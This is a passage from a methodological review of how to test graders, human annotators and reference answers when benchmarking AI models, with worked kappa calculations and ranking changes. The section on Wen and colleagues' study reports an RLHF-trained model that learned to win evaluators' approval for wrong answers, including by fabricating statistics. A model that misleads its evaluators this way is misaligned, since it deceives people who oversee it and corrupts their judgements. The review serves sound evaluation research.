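| Total | 205 | 95 | 300 |

Observed agreement is (190 + 88) ÷ 300 = 0.9267. The grader accepted 197 of the 300 answers and people accepted 205, so by chance both would accept 197/300 × 205/300 = 0.4487 of them. Both would reject 103/300 × 95/300 = 0.1087. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.5574, which gives:

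kappa = (0.9267 − 0.5574) ÷ (1 − 0.5574) = 0.83

Kappa falls when nearly all the answers are correct, even if the annotators agree just as often. Suppose two annotators disagree on 22 of 300 answers, and each marks 285 as correct. They both accept 274, both reject 4, and each accepts 11 that the other rejects. Observed agreement is 0.927, but chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, so kappa is only 0.23.

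Kanaan and colleagues encountered this problem when two annotators checked 50 of their test items. The annotators disagreed about only one item on each of four yes-or-no questions, yet kappa was 0.79 for three questions and 0.66 for the other. The team also reported a prevalence-adjusted kappa, calculated by doubling the observed agreement and subtracting 1, which was 0.96 for all four.

The effect can also make annotators look less reliable when they judge a more accurate model. On Natural Questions, Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.92 for GPT-3.5's answers and 0.86 for Bing Chat's. But Bing Chat was right more often, which raises chance agreement. If it had been right only as often as GPT-3.5, the same observed agreement would have given a kappa of about 0.90, so its higher accuracy explains more than half of the gap.

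A low kappa on a sample of mostly correct answers is still a useful warning that the sample has too few wrong answers to show whether the annotators can recognise them. Including more answers that the score rejected usually helps, but it also changes the agreement expected by chance, so kappas from samples drawn differently aren't directly comparable. Publishing all four counts lets readers calculate the measure they need.

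Kamalloo and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa, a close relative of Cohen's, of 0.73 for Natural Questions and 0.84 for CuratedTREC. The two values can be compared fairly because chance agreement, inferred from the disagreement rates, was almost the same for both, at about 0.50 and 0.51. The higher kappa therefore reflects fewer disagreements rather than a different mix of answers.

It also helps to look at which labels the annotators confuse. In another audit by Kanaan and colleagues, two people sorted texts into four categories, including "true" and "unverifiable". Kappa was only 0.15, but every disagreement was between those two labels, and the annotators agreed perfectly on whether a text was problematic. In an accuracy check, confusing "true" with "unverifiable" would matter, because only "true" earns credit. The remedy would be a clearer rule on how much evidence a verdict needs.

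### Settling disagreements

Adjudication means having an item judged again when earlier judgements differ. The adjudicator should not see the earlier verdicts, for the same reason that annotators should not see the score. If only two verdicts are possible, a third annotator always produces a majority, but on an ambiguous question that majority may reflect little more than the third annotator's habits.

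Adjudication can affect a close ranking. In Kamalloo's study, few-shot InstructGPT led FiD-KD by about eight answers, while the third annotator settled 202 question-and-answer pairs. A team can test how much the ranking depends on adjudication by ranking the models on each original annotator's verdicts alone. If the two rankings differ, the winner depends on the third annotator's verdicts.

Disagreements between an automatic grader and a person also have to be adjudicated, and Grayzel's study shows how hard the adjudication is to interpret. An expert graded 1,000 proofs from 0 to 7, with 6 or more counting as a pass. A panel of three cheap models graded the same proofs and passed a proof only if all three models did. The panel and the expert disagreed on 121 proofs. A stronger model, GPT-5.5, then regraded 40 of these without seeing the earlier grades.

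| | Disputed proofs | Regraded | GPT-5.5 agreed with the panel | GPT-5.5 agreed with the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel passed, expert failed | 45 | 25 | 10 | 15 |
| Panel failed, expert passed | 76 | 15 | 8 | 7 |
| Total | 121 | 40 | 18 | 22 |

The paper says that GPT-5.5 agreed with the expert slightly more often in both groups, but in the second group it agreed with the panel on 8 proofs and the expert on 7. The panel's overall share of 45% is also unweighted, even though the smaller group of disputes supplied most of the regraded proofs. Weighting each group by its number of disputes raises the panel's share to about 48%. Forty proofs are too few for either figure to show which side is right more often.

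Many of the disputes arose from the grading rules more than from misread proofs. The panel's models could give only 0, 1, 6 or 7. In 32 of the 45 cases where the panel passed a proof that the expert failed, the expert had given a 4 or 5. A model that also judged a proof mostly sound but with a gap had to choose between 1 and 6, and 6 is a pass. GPT-5.5 had the same instructions and therefore the same problem. Its explanations often depended on one technical point, such as whether a proof may cite a classical theorem without proving it. The written definition of a correct answer should settle such points. If the same point keeps causing disputes, the team should add a rule for it and recheck every affected answer.

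Regrading only the disputed proofs also inflates the grader's measured agreement, because it can turn disagreements into agreements but never the reverse. The panel agreed with the expert on 879 of the 1,000 proofs, or 88%. If GPT-5.5's verdicts replaced the expert's on all the disputed proofs at the rates in the table, agreement would rise to about 94%. Grayzel does not claim this higher figure.

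The remedy is to mix undisputed items in with the disputed ones without marking them. The adjudicator then can't assume that someone has already made a mistake on every item. The undisputed items also reveal errors that both earlier verdicts share. Suppose the team had added 40 undisputed proofs and GPT-5.5 had overturned two of them. That would suggest about 44 shared errors among the 879, and agreement would fall from 94% back to about 89%. The check by Kanaan and colleagues was similar in that half of its trials came from each of the program's verdicts and the annotators couldn't tell which. A team can also add items whose answers it already knows, which the next section covers.

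### Signs of a badly run check

A published human check may report high agreement and still be a poor guide to which model is better. Several signs should make a reader cautious:

- Different annotators judged different models. Wang and colleagues gave one annotator the answers from FiD, GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-3.5, another GPT-4's, and a third Bing Chat's, "for convenience". Bing Chat's lead of 1.1 points over GPT-4 on Natural Questions could therefore come from a more lenient annotator. The reversal between FiD and ChatGPT-3.5 is safer, because one person judged both. Differences between raters can be large: when two people rated the trustworthiness of the same 180 texts for Kanaan and colleagues, their averages were 3.53 and 2.75 on a five-point scale.

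- The annotators knew which model they were judging. Wang's annotators collected the answers from GPT-4 and Bing Chat themselves through the models' web pages, so their verdicts on those two systems were not blind.

- The labels cover only one model. All 300 answers in the *AMA-Bench* check came from GPT-5.2, but the benchmark uses the same grader to rank many other systems. The check can't show whether the grader treats those systems equally. Its annotators also worked with the reference answer in view, so it mainly tests whether the grader matches answers to references as people do.

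- Every score went up after the human check. This can happen honestly when a score is too strict, but it also happens when annotators can't overrule a match with a wrong reference, or when the team reviews only rejections.

- The paper gives an agreement figure without saying how the team drew the sample, how many answers were wrong, or whether the annotators discussed the answers first. Agreement after discussion says little about how reliable either person's own verdicts are.

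- The team looked again at some labels after seeing the ranking. Even if each correction is right, a search for mistakes that stops when the expected model takes the lead will favour that model.

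## Testing whether the annotators are right

Two annotators who work separately and follow the same guide can agree on nearly every answer and still make the same mistakes, because an answer that misleads one careful reader will often mislead another.

### Agreement and shared mistakes

Suppose two annotators judge 100 answers, of which 70 are correct and 30 are wrong. Both accept ten of the wrong answers, which are plausible inventions, and judge the other 90 correctly. They agree on every answer, so kappa is 1 and there are no disagreements for a third annotator to settle. But they have accepted a third of the wrong answers. If most of those came from one model, their judgements will overstate that model's accuracy.

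Real annotators do seem to share mistakes. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had 475 crowdworkers check 1,918 sentences from the replies of Google's Gemini models, and compared their verdicts with labels from more careful human raters. Single verdicts were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote of the five or six verdicts on each sentence was right 80.6% of the time. If the crowdworkers had made their mistakes independently, a vote of five would have been right about 90% of the time. The vote gained much less than that, which suggests that people tended to go wrong on the same sentences. (Some of these apparent mistakes may be errors in the careful raters' labels.)

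Adding more annotators of the same kind won't correct mistakes they all make. To find these mistakes, the team needs answers that it has confirmed to be true or false in some other way.

### Confident answers and missed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether a confident tone makes factual errors harder to notice. They had five language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. They gave the models hidden instructions to sound cautious and unsure for some outputs, and authoritative and persuasive for others. For the remaining outputs, they either asked for simple or complex language or gave no style instruction.

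Crowdworkers marked whether each of 1,500 outputs contained a factual error, with instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. To estimate the true error rates, the three authors carefully annotated 300 outputs themselves. The figures below exclude outputs in which the model refused the task.

| Tone | Outputs with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the authors |
|---|---|---|
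| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers and the authors ranked the three tones in opposite orders. Someone relying on the crowdworkers' judgements would have picked the assertive version, in which the authors found the most errors.

The authors' percentages rest on few outputs. They are consistent with 6 errors in 48 cautious outputs, 12 in 59 with no instruction, and 14 in 57 assertive ones, so the authors' ordering of the tones could easily be due to chance. Chance is a much weaker explanation for the crowdworkers' failure on assertive outputs, because the 95% confidence interval around the authors' 24.6% runs from about 15% to 37%, far above the crowdworkers' 2.2%. For cautious outputs, the interval runs from about 6% to 25%, which just includes the crowdworkers' 7.1%.

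The authors are also imperfect experts. They had written the instructions and knew what they expected to find, so they could recognise an assertive output and may have checked it more carefully for errors. They concede that their labels are "not strictly an unbiased set". Cautious outputs also tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims that could be false, so the instructions changed more than tone. A cleaner experiment would present the same facts and errors in both tones.

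An earlier experiment in the same paper shows why ordinary attention checks are not enough. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed annotators an output that the model had written for a different request. Annotators rated it below the output beside it more than 97% of the time, so nearly all of them were paying attention. But they also marked more factual errors in the misplaced outputs, even though answering the wrong question doesn't make a statement false. A bad overall impression apparently influenced their judgements of the facts. Annotators who dislike one model's style could misjudge its accuracy in the same way.

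### Arguments from a model trained on approval

Developers often train models on human approval, which could teach a model to sound right as well as to be right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, compared a model before and after such training. In RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers usually train a second model to predict people's judgements, then reward the first model for outputs the second scores highly.

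The main test used questions on passages of about 5,000 tokens. The model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. Wen's team trained it with two rewards. One came from people's judgements of answers and arguments on this kind of question, and the other from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chat models.

Thirty-five evaluators, chosen from 45 recruits by screening, judged answers to 250 questions. They saw the passage, both options and the model's argument, and had three minutes to decide. They earned twice as much for a correct judgement, didn't know which version of the model had written the answer, and never saw the same question twice.

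| | Reward from judgements on this task | Reward from Chatbot Arena votes |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval after training | 6.0 points | 9.4 points |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% |
| Wrong answers accepted, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% |

The model's correctness barely improved when Wen's team measured it against the fixed answer key. Someone who ranked the two versions by human approval would have concluded that training had made the model six to nine points more accurate. The key was also a human judgement, but groups of three to five people had settled it without a time limit, so it was the better guide here.

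An error rate of 58.5% is worse than tossing a coin. Since the model was right about half the time, this rate implies that evaluators accepted wrong answers more often than correct ones, so their J was negative.

Wen and colleagues found that the trained model argued more consistently than the original and fabricated more convincing evidence. In one case it supported a wrong answer with invented economic statistics, which an evaluator then cited as the reason for agreeing. Evaluators used the full three minutes for both versions, so lack of effort doesn't explain the result. A few gullible evaluators don't explain it either, because at least 71% of evaluators made more errors when judging the trained model, whichever reward it was trained with.

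The evaluators had only three minutes, though, and most adults need around 15 to read a passage of 5,000 tokens, so the evaluators could only search it for support. That limit may be realistic for cheap annotation, but the result is weak evidence about people who have time to check.

The training setup further limits what can be learned from the study. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that training had cut the stories to fewer than 500 tokens. By GPT-4o's estimate, this made 86–88% of the questions unanswerable. The model that supplied the reward was not given the story. The Llama model therefore had no way to learn which answers were right, and could earn more reward only by arguing better.

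Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the full stories, a newer Llama model and step-by-step reasoning, using the reward based on Chatbot Arena votes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human study or test the other reward, and they accept that training on human feedback can in principle encourage misleading answers. Their result seriously weakens the claim that standard RLHF encourages such answers, but it does not change the human study's finding that screened, paid readers accepted about two-thirds of the wrong answers when the arguments were good enough.

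### Specialists and planted errors

Expert annotators also need testing. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in research reports written by AI systems that search the web. The specialists had published in the relevant areas, proposed the research questions themselves, and chosen the reports they felt most confident checking. They knew their full pay depended on passing hidden tests.

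The test set of 621 claims included 143 known-answer items. Huang's team made 120 of them by planting an error in a sentence from a report. For example, one edit swapped the findings of two cited papers, and another changed a frequency of one in 1,000 bacterial cells to one in 300. Making items this way takes little work, because the team only has to confirm that its own edit is false. The other 23 were narrow claims that the team had confirmed against their cited source.

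Working alone, the specialists judged 60.8% of the hidden items correctly. The team then used a protocol called audit-then-score:

1. A model checks every claim and gives a verdict with evidence.
2. Where its verdict differs from the current label, a specialist compares the model's case with the case for that label.
3. If the model's case is stronger, the specialist changes the label and records the new reasoning.
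4. The team scores the model against the revised labels, which become the starting point for the next round.

After the solo round, the specialists did three rounds of auditing, each with a stronger model-based checker. They didn't know how good each checker was, and the instructions warned them that both the checkers and their own labels contained errors. Their accuracy on the hidden items rose to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9%. The work took less time as fewer disputes remained, and the solo round took 65.5% of the specialists' total time.

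Huang and colleagues conclude that experts are far more reliable as auditors than as solo labellers, but the mix of test items makes both headline figures hard to interpret. Because 120 of the 143 items were false, someone who rejected every claim unread would have scored 84%. The experts didn't know how many were false, so their 60.8% is less surprising than it seems, though becoming more suspicious of claims in general would have raised their score even if they had got no better at telling true from false.

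The 60.8% also doesn't estimate the specialists' accuracy on ordinary claims. If they accepted all 23 true items, they caught 64 of the 120 planted errors, or 53%. Of the other claims in the test set, 27% were unsupported according to the final labels. At the same rates, the specialists would have judged about 87% of these other claims correctly. That figure would be high only because most of the claims were supported, and readers couldn't tell from it that the specialists missed nearly half of the errors.

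The published percentages for the first audit convert into exact counts, which show how the specialists handled the model's evidence.

| Before the audit | Hidden items | Correct after the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist and model both right | 64 | 64 |
| Specialist wrong, model right | 40 | 32 |
| Specialist right, model wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Specialist and model both wrong | 16 | 0 |
| Total | 143 | 115 |

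The model alone was right on 104 of the 143 items, or 73%, so the specialists did better than they would have by always deferring to it. But on four (17%) of the 23 items where the specialist was initially right and the model was wrong, the model led the specialist to abandon the right verdict. The paper reports this as 2.8%, which is a share of all 143 items.

The specialists corrected none of the 16 items that they and the model both got wrong, because the protocol reviews only disagreements. Such an audit can catch errors that people share with one another, but misses those the model also makes. A team that compares two models should therefore avoid using either of them, or a closely related model, to supply the evidence.

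The study's results also appear to come from only five people, since each specialist checked three reports and the test set has 15. No comparison group rechecked the disputed claims without a model's evidence, so some of the improvement may come simply from looking again. Even so, the first solo round is strong evidence that expertise and an incentive to be careful don't guarantee that annotators will catch errors in long technical text, though short factual questions should be easier.

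### When a model's argument helps

Model-written arguments made people less accurate in Wen's study and more accurate in Huang's. The studies differ in several ways that could explain the opposite results.

| | Wen and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Three minutes per answer | No short limit; roughly 25 minutes per claim on average |
| Sources | One passage, too long to read in the time | The published literature and the web |
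| Rival case | None; only the model's argument | The specialist's earlier verdict and the case for it |
| Model's accuracy | About half, with two options | 73% of hidden items in the first audit |
| Model's training | Rewarded for arguments likely to win approval | Not trained to persuade these specialists |

(The 25 minutes is the 400 hours spent on the whole benchmark divided by its 944 claims.)

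Neither study varied these conditions separately, so we can't tell from them which matters most. Other evidence suggests that no single condition is a reliable safeguard. In a second experiment by Wen's team, programmers had ten minutes to judge a program and could run it, but their acceptance of wrong programs still rose from 29.6% to 47.9% after the model's training.

Access to sources can also fail to correct annotators' mistakes. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), people who researched long answers from a 2023 version of GPT-4 online became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. People who start by believing an answer may search mainly for evidence that supports it.

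In one experiment, Recchia and colleagues had some participants read the model's arguments for both possible answers before discussing the question with it. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but not overall.

What a model shows annotators also affects their judgements. Jain and colleagues built an AI fact-checker and tested different ways of using it to help crowdworkers. Showing its verdict, explanation and confidence made people rely on it too much. Showing only search results and quoted evidence helped when the fact-checker was right and did no harm when it was wrong, though this benefit disappeared as people gained practice.

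Annotators in an ordinary accuracy check are in a position more like that of Wen's evaluators than that of Huang's specialists. A long chat answer often includes an argument for its own correctness, and nobody presents the opposing case. A sensible precaution is to show annotators only the direct reply at first, have them look for evidence and record a verdict, and then show them the full answer. If the team wants a model to help, the model should provide sources rather than conclusions, and only after the first verdict. The team should keep both verdicts to count how often the extra material changed a right verdict to a wrong one.

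### Tests to run on the annotators

**Hidden known-answer items** are the most direct test. The team mixes answers it has already confirmed as true or false into the normal work, without marking them. About half should be true and half false. The team should report the annotators' sensitivity and specificity separately, which avoids the problem with Huang's single accuracy figure. Some of the false items should be real model errors, because invented errors may be easier or harder to spot.

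The items should also imitate the styles of the models under comparison. The team can write the same false fact once as a bare phrase and once as a confident paragraph, then give the two versions to different annotators. Hosking's team came close to running this experiment. An 80% chance of detecting a drop in specificity from 85% to 75% requires about 250 judgements of false items in each style. A few dozen will reveal only large differences.

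**An untimed expert recheck** tests the annotators on mistakes that models actually make. The team gives a random subsample of each model's answers to someone who knows the subject, has no time limit and has no stake in the result. As in adjudication, this person should not see the earlier verdicts. The expert can be wrong too, so the team should include a few of the known-answer items.

Annotators' error rates for each model and answer style show whether their mistakes could change the ranking. For example, annotators might judge a terse model's answers well but accept too many of a verbose model's confident mistakes. The formula for the expected score of an imperfect automatic measure also applies to an imperfect annotator.

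| | Model A (terse) | Model B (verbose) |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 75% | 70% |
| Correct answers that annotators accept | 97% | 97% |
| Wrong answers that annotators accept | 10% | 40% |
| Accuracy according to annotators | 75% | 80% |

The annotators put B five points ahead when it is really five points behind. Measured across both models, their error rates would look tolerable.

A small recheck would expose the problem. In a sample of 100 accepted and 100 rejected answers from each model, an accurate expert would overturn about 3 of A's acceptances and 15 of B's, and about 10 rejections for each model. The team should then compare A's and B's answers of similar length and tone. If the difference in error rates disappears, style is the likely cause, and judging only the direct replies may remove its effect. If the difference remains, B may be making mistakes that are harder to check,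 and those answers need annotators with more time or subject knowledge.

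## Testing whether the reference answers are right

A careful recheck sometimes shows that the annotators were right and the reference answer was wrong. A wrong reference can change the score of every model tested on that question. These errors matter most when a team is comparing very accurate models.

### How a reference answer fails

Some reference answers are wrong from the start. In the BIRD benchmark, models turn questions into SQL database queries. An annotator writes the reference query, and a model's query counts as correct if it returns the same result. One question asks which schools have the most pupils in grades 1 to 12, but the reference query also counts kindergarten pupils. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin and Zhu (2026) found this error in three questions.

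Other references become wrong over time. If a reference names a country's prime minister, it is wrong once someone else takes office, and models with recent knowledge then lose points for correct answers. A reference can also be incomplete, like the one that left out the US Postal Service as an example of a government monopoly. Sometimes two respectable sources give different birth years for the same person, and the benchmark stores only one.

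The question itself may be flawed. Another BIRD item asks which driver had the slowest third lap in the French Grand Prix. It doesn't specify the year, or whether to give the driver's name or ID number. The reference query also sorts lap times as text instead of numbers, which can put them in the wrong order. Jin and Zhu had to rewrite both the question and the query.

Wrong reference answers spread when developers build new benchmarks from old ones. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, found that later benchmarks had copied wrong answers from MMLU-Pro and from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Model graders sometimes overrule a wrong reference answer, which hides the error.

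### Why strong models are affected most

If 5% of a benchmark's references are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores only 95%. The table shows the scores of less accurate models, assuming they are as accurate on the questions with wrong references as on the others and never give the reference's wrong answer.

| True accuracy | Score | Answers marked wrong | Share of those that are really correct |
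|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 57.0% | 43.0% | 7% |
| 90% | 85.5% | 14.5% | 31% |
| 98% | 93.1% | 6.9% | 71% |

Nearly all of the weakest model's answers that are marked wrong really are wrong, but most of the strongest model's are correct answers to questions with bad reference answers.

Real models do sometimes give the reference's wrong answer, perhaps because they learned from the same faulty source or saw the benchmark in training. Let w be the share of wrong references, t a model's accuracy on the other questions, and m how often it reproduces a wrong reference. Then:

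score = (1 − w) × t + w × m

Suppose model A is right on 97% of the questions with correct references and model B on 96%. A reproduces 10% of the wrong references and B reproduces 40%. If 5% of the references are wrong (w = 5%), A scores 0.95 × 0.97 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 92.7%, and B scores 0.95 × 0.96 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 93.2%. B scores higher even though A is more accurate on the questions with correct references and repeats fewer of the wrong ones.

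Errors in reference answers were easier to ignore when models were weaker. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) published *TruthfulQA*, a set of 817 questions designed to draw out common misconceptions, and asked two outside researchers to test the reference answers. One chose between a true and a false answer to each of 100 questions and disagreed with the references on 7%. The other answered 250 questions, and 6% of those answers were false according to the references.

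Lin and colleagues suspected that mistakes by the two researchers had inflated both figures. They also argued that the disputes didn't affect their main results, because the models they tested generally differed by more than 6 or 7 points. That was reasonable when the best model was truthful on 58% of questions, but the same dispute rate could easily determine which of two models ranks higher when both score above 90%.

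### What correction does to rankings

Jin and Zhu checked two database-query benchmarks and found faults in 263 of the 498 questions in a subset of BIRD (52.8%) and in 76 of 121 questions from Spider 2.0-Snow (62.8%). These counts include ambiguous questions, so fewer than half of the references may be plainly wrong. Jin and Zhu then drew 100 BIRD questions at random, repaired 48 of them, and ran 16 systems on the original and repaired sets.

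| System | Rank before repair | Rank after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual-SQL | 1 | 7 |
| OpenSearch-SQL | 2 | 11 |
| GSR | 4 | 13 |
| GenaSQL | 6 | 1 (tied) |
| CHESS | 7 | 1 (tied) |
| MAC-SQL | 14 | 5 |

CHESS's score rose from 62% to 81% when the reference answers changed. In five of the questions it gained, annotators had forgotten to tell the database to count each item only once. SFT CodeS-15B had made the same mistake on two of these questions, so it lost credit for them.

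The Spearman correlation between the rankings before and after repair was 0.32. With 16 systems, a rough 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.7, so the two rankings could be unrelated or fairly similar. The small sample of questions is probably not the main reason the correlation is low, because the ranking on the 100 unrepaired questions correlated at 0.85 with the ranking on the full set. But each system's score on 100 questions has a standard error of four or five points, so the new ranking is also imprecise.

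Besides rewriting 41 reference queries, Jin and Zhu rewrote 19 questions, corrected background information for 17, and changed the database for six so that wrong queries would no longer return the right result by luck. When people corrected only the queries, the ranking correlated at 0.59 with the ranking after full repair. Fixing references while leaving unclear questions in place can therefore still produce a misleading ranking.

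In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) revised the reference labels while keeping the questions and the models' answers fixed. In each question, a model sees a word in a sentence and picks the sense that fits from a list of dictionary definitions. Another team had already corrected the original labels in 2022. Philippov and colleagues used a panel built around GPT-5.5 to flag 363 of the 4,917 remaining items, and three lexicographers reviewed them. The team changed a label if at least two of the three agreed on a different sense. They changed 211 labels, kept 96, and removed 56 items because the lexicographers reached no majority or most of them found no good answer.

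| System | Original labels | 2022 labels | 2026 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4 | 91.8 | 95.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 85.6 | 91.9 | 95.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.2 | 92.1 | 94.9 |
| SANDWiCH | 86.6 | 86.1 | 85.2 |
| ConSeC | 81.8 | 84.2 | 84.9 |

SANDWiCH, a specialised system, ranked first of the eleven tested when scored against the original labels and sixth when scored against the 2026 labels. The latest correction changed the marking of 190 of GPT-5.5's answers from wrong to right and 5 from right to wrong. For ConSeC, another specialised system, it changed 113 from wrong to right and 79 from right to wrong.

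Replacing the 2022 labels with the corrected 2026 labels reversed the order of the top three systems and left the other eight in place. The top three were within 0.3 points of each other on the old labels and within 0.7 points on the new ones. Philippov and colleagues found no reliable difference between them on the new labels, so buyers should not use either order to choose between them.

The way reference answers are made can also favour one system over another. In *Same Output, Different Gold*, Kulshreshtha, Dalmia and Mukherji (2026) studied a benchmark in which annotators mark personal data, such as names and phone numbers, in texts in six languages. They treated two annotators' work as the output of competing systems and scored it against both the labels released with the benchmark and an expert's new annotation of 2,628 texts.

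| | Annotator A | Annotator B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 against the shipped labels | 91.6 | 88.8 | 2.8 |
| F1 against the expert's labels | 86.7 | 86.8 | −0.1 |

F1 here counts marked passages, not words. Annotator A's lead disappeared because the released labels were partly copied from A's work. When the annotators disagreed and nobody adjudicated, the software kept A's version 98.7% of the time. In Hindi, A went from 4.0 points ahead to 1.3 points behind, although the 1.3-point gap could be due to chance. Nobody has measured the size of this effect for model answers, but the same risk exists whenever a benchmark's references come from one of the models being tested.

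Model rankings can also change little when many reference answers are corrected. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) studied ImageNet-Hard, a set of images that an earlier classifier had failed to recognise. About half of them come from ImageNet, and other researchers had since relabelled these by hand. By the new labels, 32% of these images had no correct answer among those the benchmark accepted. Yet when Guo rescored 103 models on them, Kendall's tau between the old and new rankings was 0.93. On a sample from the whole benchmark, with corrections supplied by two language models, it was 0.90.

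These models range from older convolutional networks to systems pretrained on billions of images, so most pairs are far enough apart to keep their order. But a tau of 0.93 means about 180 of the 5,253 pairs swapped, and models in the top ten moved by up to two places. The old labels were adequate for separating good models from poor ones. Choosing among the best few is harder, and the word-sense results are the better guide for that.

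### Repair and selection in SimpleQA Verified

A benchmark with "verified" in its name may differ from the original mostly in which questions it contains. For example, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut OpenAI's SimpleQA from 4,326 questions to 1,000 to make *SimpleQA Verified*.

| Reason for removal | Questions removed | Questions left |
|---|---|---|
| Same source page as another question, or nearly the same wording | 1,662 | 2,664 |
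| Source website limits how AI developers may use its pages | 809 | 1,855 |
| Too many questions on one topic or with one type of answer | 637 | 1,218 |
| Ambiguous question or conflicting sources | 145 | 1,073 |
| Too easy for leading models | 73 | 1,000 |

Only 145 of the 3,326 questions removed from SimpleQA (4%) were removed for reasons related to whether the reference answer was right. Half of the removed questions were duplicates. For example, SimpleQA had 119 questions about when various Colombian towns were founded. Removing duplicates makes the benchmark more varied, but it doesn't make the remaining reference answers more accurate.

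Haas and colleagues checked the reference answers to the remaining 1,218 questions, using the original source pages and several models with web search. They removed 145 questions, corrected some answers, and gave numerical answers an acceptable range, like those in *KoSimpleQA*.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 54.0 to 56.5 as the team resolved conflicting sources, then to 58.4 when they added the ranges without changing the questions. (The score is another kind of F1, which combines accuracy on all questions with accuracy on attempted ones.) Dropping the easiest questions then lowered the score to 55.6.

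The 145 removed questions are 12% of those checked, but this figure does not estimate SimpleQA's error rate. When choosing which of several similar questions to keep, the team preferred those that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered incorrectly. A model can be marked wrong because the question is hard or because the reference is wrong, so selecting questions that models fail also selects for wrong references. Guo measured this effect on ImageNet. Overall, 11.1% of labels were wrong, compared with 61% for images that all 66 classifiers in one group got wrong.

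Selecting questions against particular models also affects the ranking. Haas and colleagues tested 13 models, and only two of the 78 possible pairs changed order between the old benchmark and the new one. DeepSeek R1 overtook Claude Opus 4, and o4-mini overtook Claude Sonnet 4. Both Claude models lost at least four points, and GPT-4o, which had helped choose the questions, lost 3.5. An earlier Claude model was also used in the selection, which could explain the two swaps as well as better references could. To isolate the effect of the references, the team would have to score every model on the same 1,073 questions against both the old and the new answers.

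### Finding suspect references

Rechecking thousands of references by hand takes a lot of work, so teams usually look first at questions where several strong models give the same answer and it differs from the reference. Land and Bikel developed a more systematic version using item response theory, a method from educational testing that jointly estimates the ability of test-takers and the properties of questions. They applied it to 114 models and about 21,000 multiple-choice and preference items.

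Their model gives the probability that a test-taker matches the reference:

P = c + (d − c) ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is how sharply the item separates weak models from strong ones. The value c is the chance that a very weak model matches the reference, and d is the chance that a very strong one does. For a sound item, d should be close to 1. If d is close to 0, models become less likely to match the reference as they get better, which suggests that the reference is wrong.

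For example, on an item with two options, where c = 0.5, a = 2 and b = 0, a model with an ability of 1 would match the reference 94% of the time if d were 1 and 6% of the time if d were 0. Land and Bikel fitted each item with both values of d and flagged it if d = 0 fit the results better.

Of the 200 items with the strongest signal, 95% had wrong references. Of all 874 flagged items, 81% had a wrong reference or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the rest. A simpler method, counting how many of the ten strongest models disagreed with the reference, reached 91.5% precision in its own top 200. That is good enough for most teams, especially since the statistical method needs many models. With only seven models, the statistical method's precision in the top 100 fell from 98% to 71%.

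GPT-5.4 made these judgements by weighing the outputs of several strong models, so the check could repeat the mistakes of the models that flagged the items. Strong models can all choose the same plausible wrong option, which looks the same as a wrong reference answer. Land and Bikel therefore describe the flagged items as "a review queue and not a relabeling". In the word-sense study, the lexicographers upheld the existing label on 96 of the 363 flagged items (26%).

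Flagging also misses many faulty items. Three percent of the roughly 18,300 unflagged items, or about 550, are faulty, compared with about 710 of the flagged items. On these figures, a team that reviewed only the flagged items would find about 56% of the faulty ones.

The same analysis can reveal that a model has learned a benchmark's mistakes. On preference items, one reward model (a model trained to score other models' answers) agreed with 78% of the flagged references, while similar models agreed with 38%. Land and Bikel can't tell whether it had seen the benchmark's data in training, but a model that has learned the mistakes scores higher when they are left uncorrected.

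### The bias from correcting only where strong models object

Checking references only where one model disagrees with them favours that model. Suppose a benchmark of 1,000 questions has 50 wrong references. Models A and B are equally accurate, and each answers 40 of those 50 questions correctly. Both are right on 32, only A is right on eight, only B is right on eight, and neither is right on two. On the ten that each model gets wrong, it gives the same wrong answer as the reference.

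The team now reviews only the questions where A disagrees with the reference, and corrects them all perfectly.

| Of the 50 questions, marked correct | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| With the original references | 10 | 10 |
| After correcting the 40 where A disagrees | 50 | 34 |
| After correcting all 50 | 40 | 40 |

Each correction is right, but A now leads by 16 questions, or 1.6 points. A gets credit for all its correct answers and keeps credit for the ten errors it shares with the references. B still gets no credit for the eight questions that only B got right.

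Something similar may have happened in the word-sense study. An item went to the lexicographers only if at least six of eight versions of GPT-5.5 disputed its label. The corrections then raised GPT-5.5's score by 3.8 points, Claude Fable 5's by 3.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 2.8. GPT-5.5 gained 0.5 points more than Claude and 1.0 more than Gemini, and these differences are larger than its final lead over either model.

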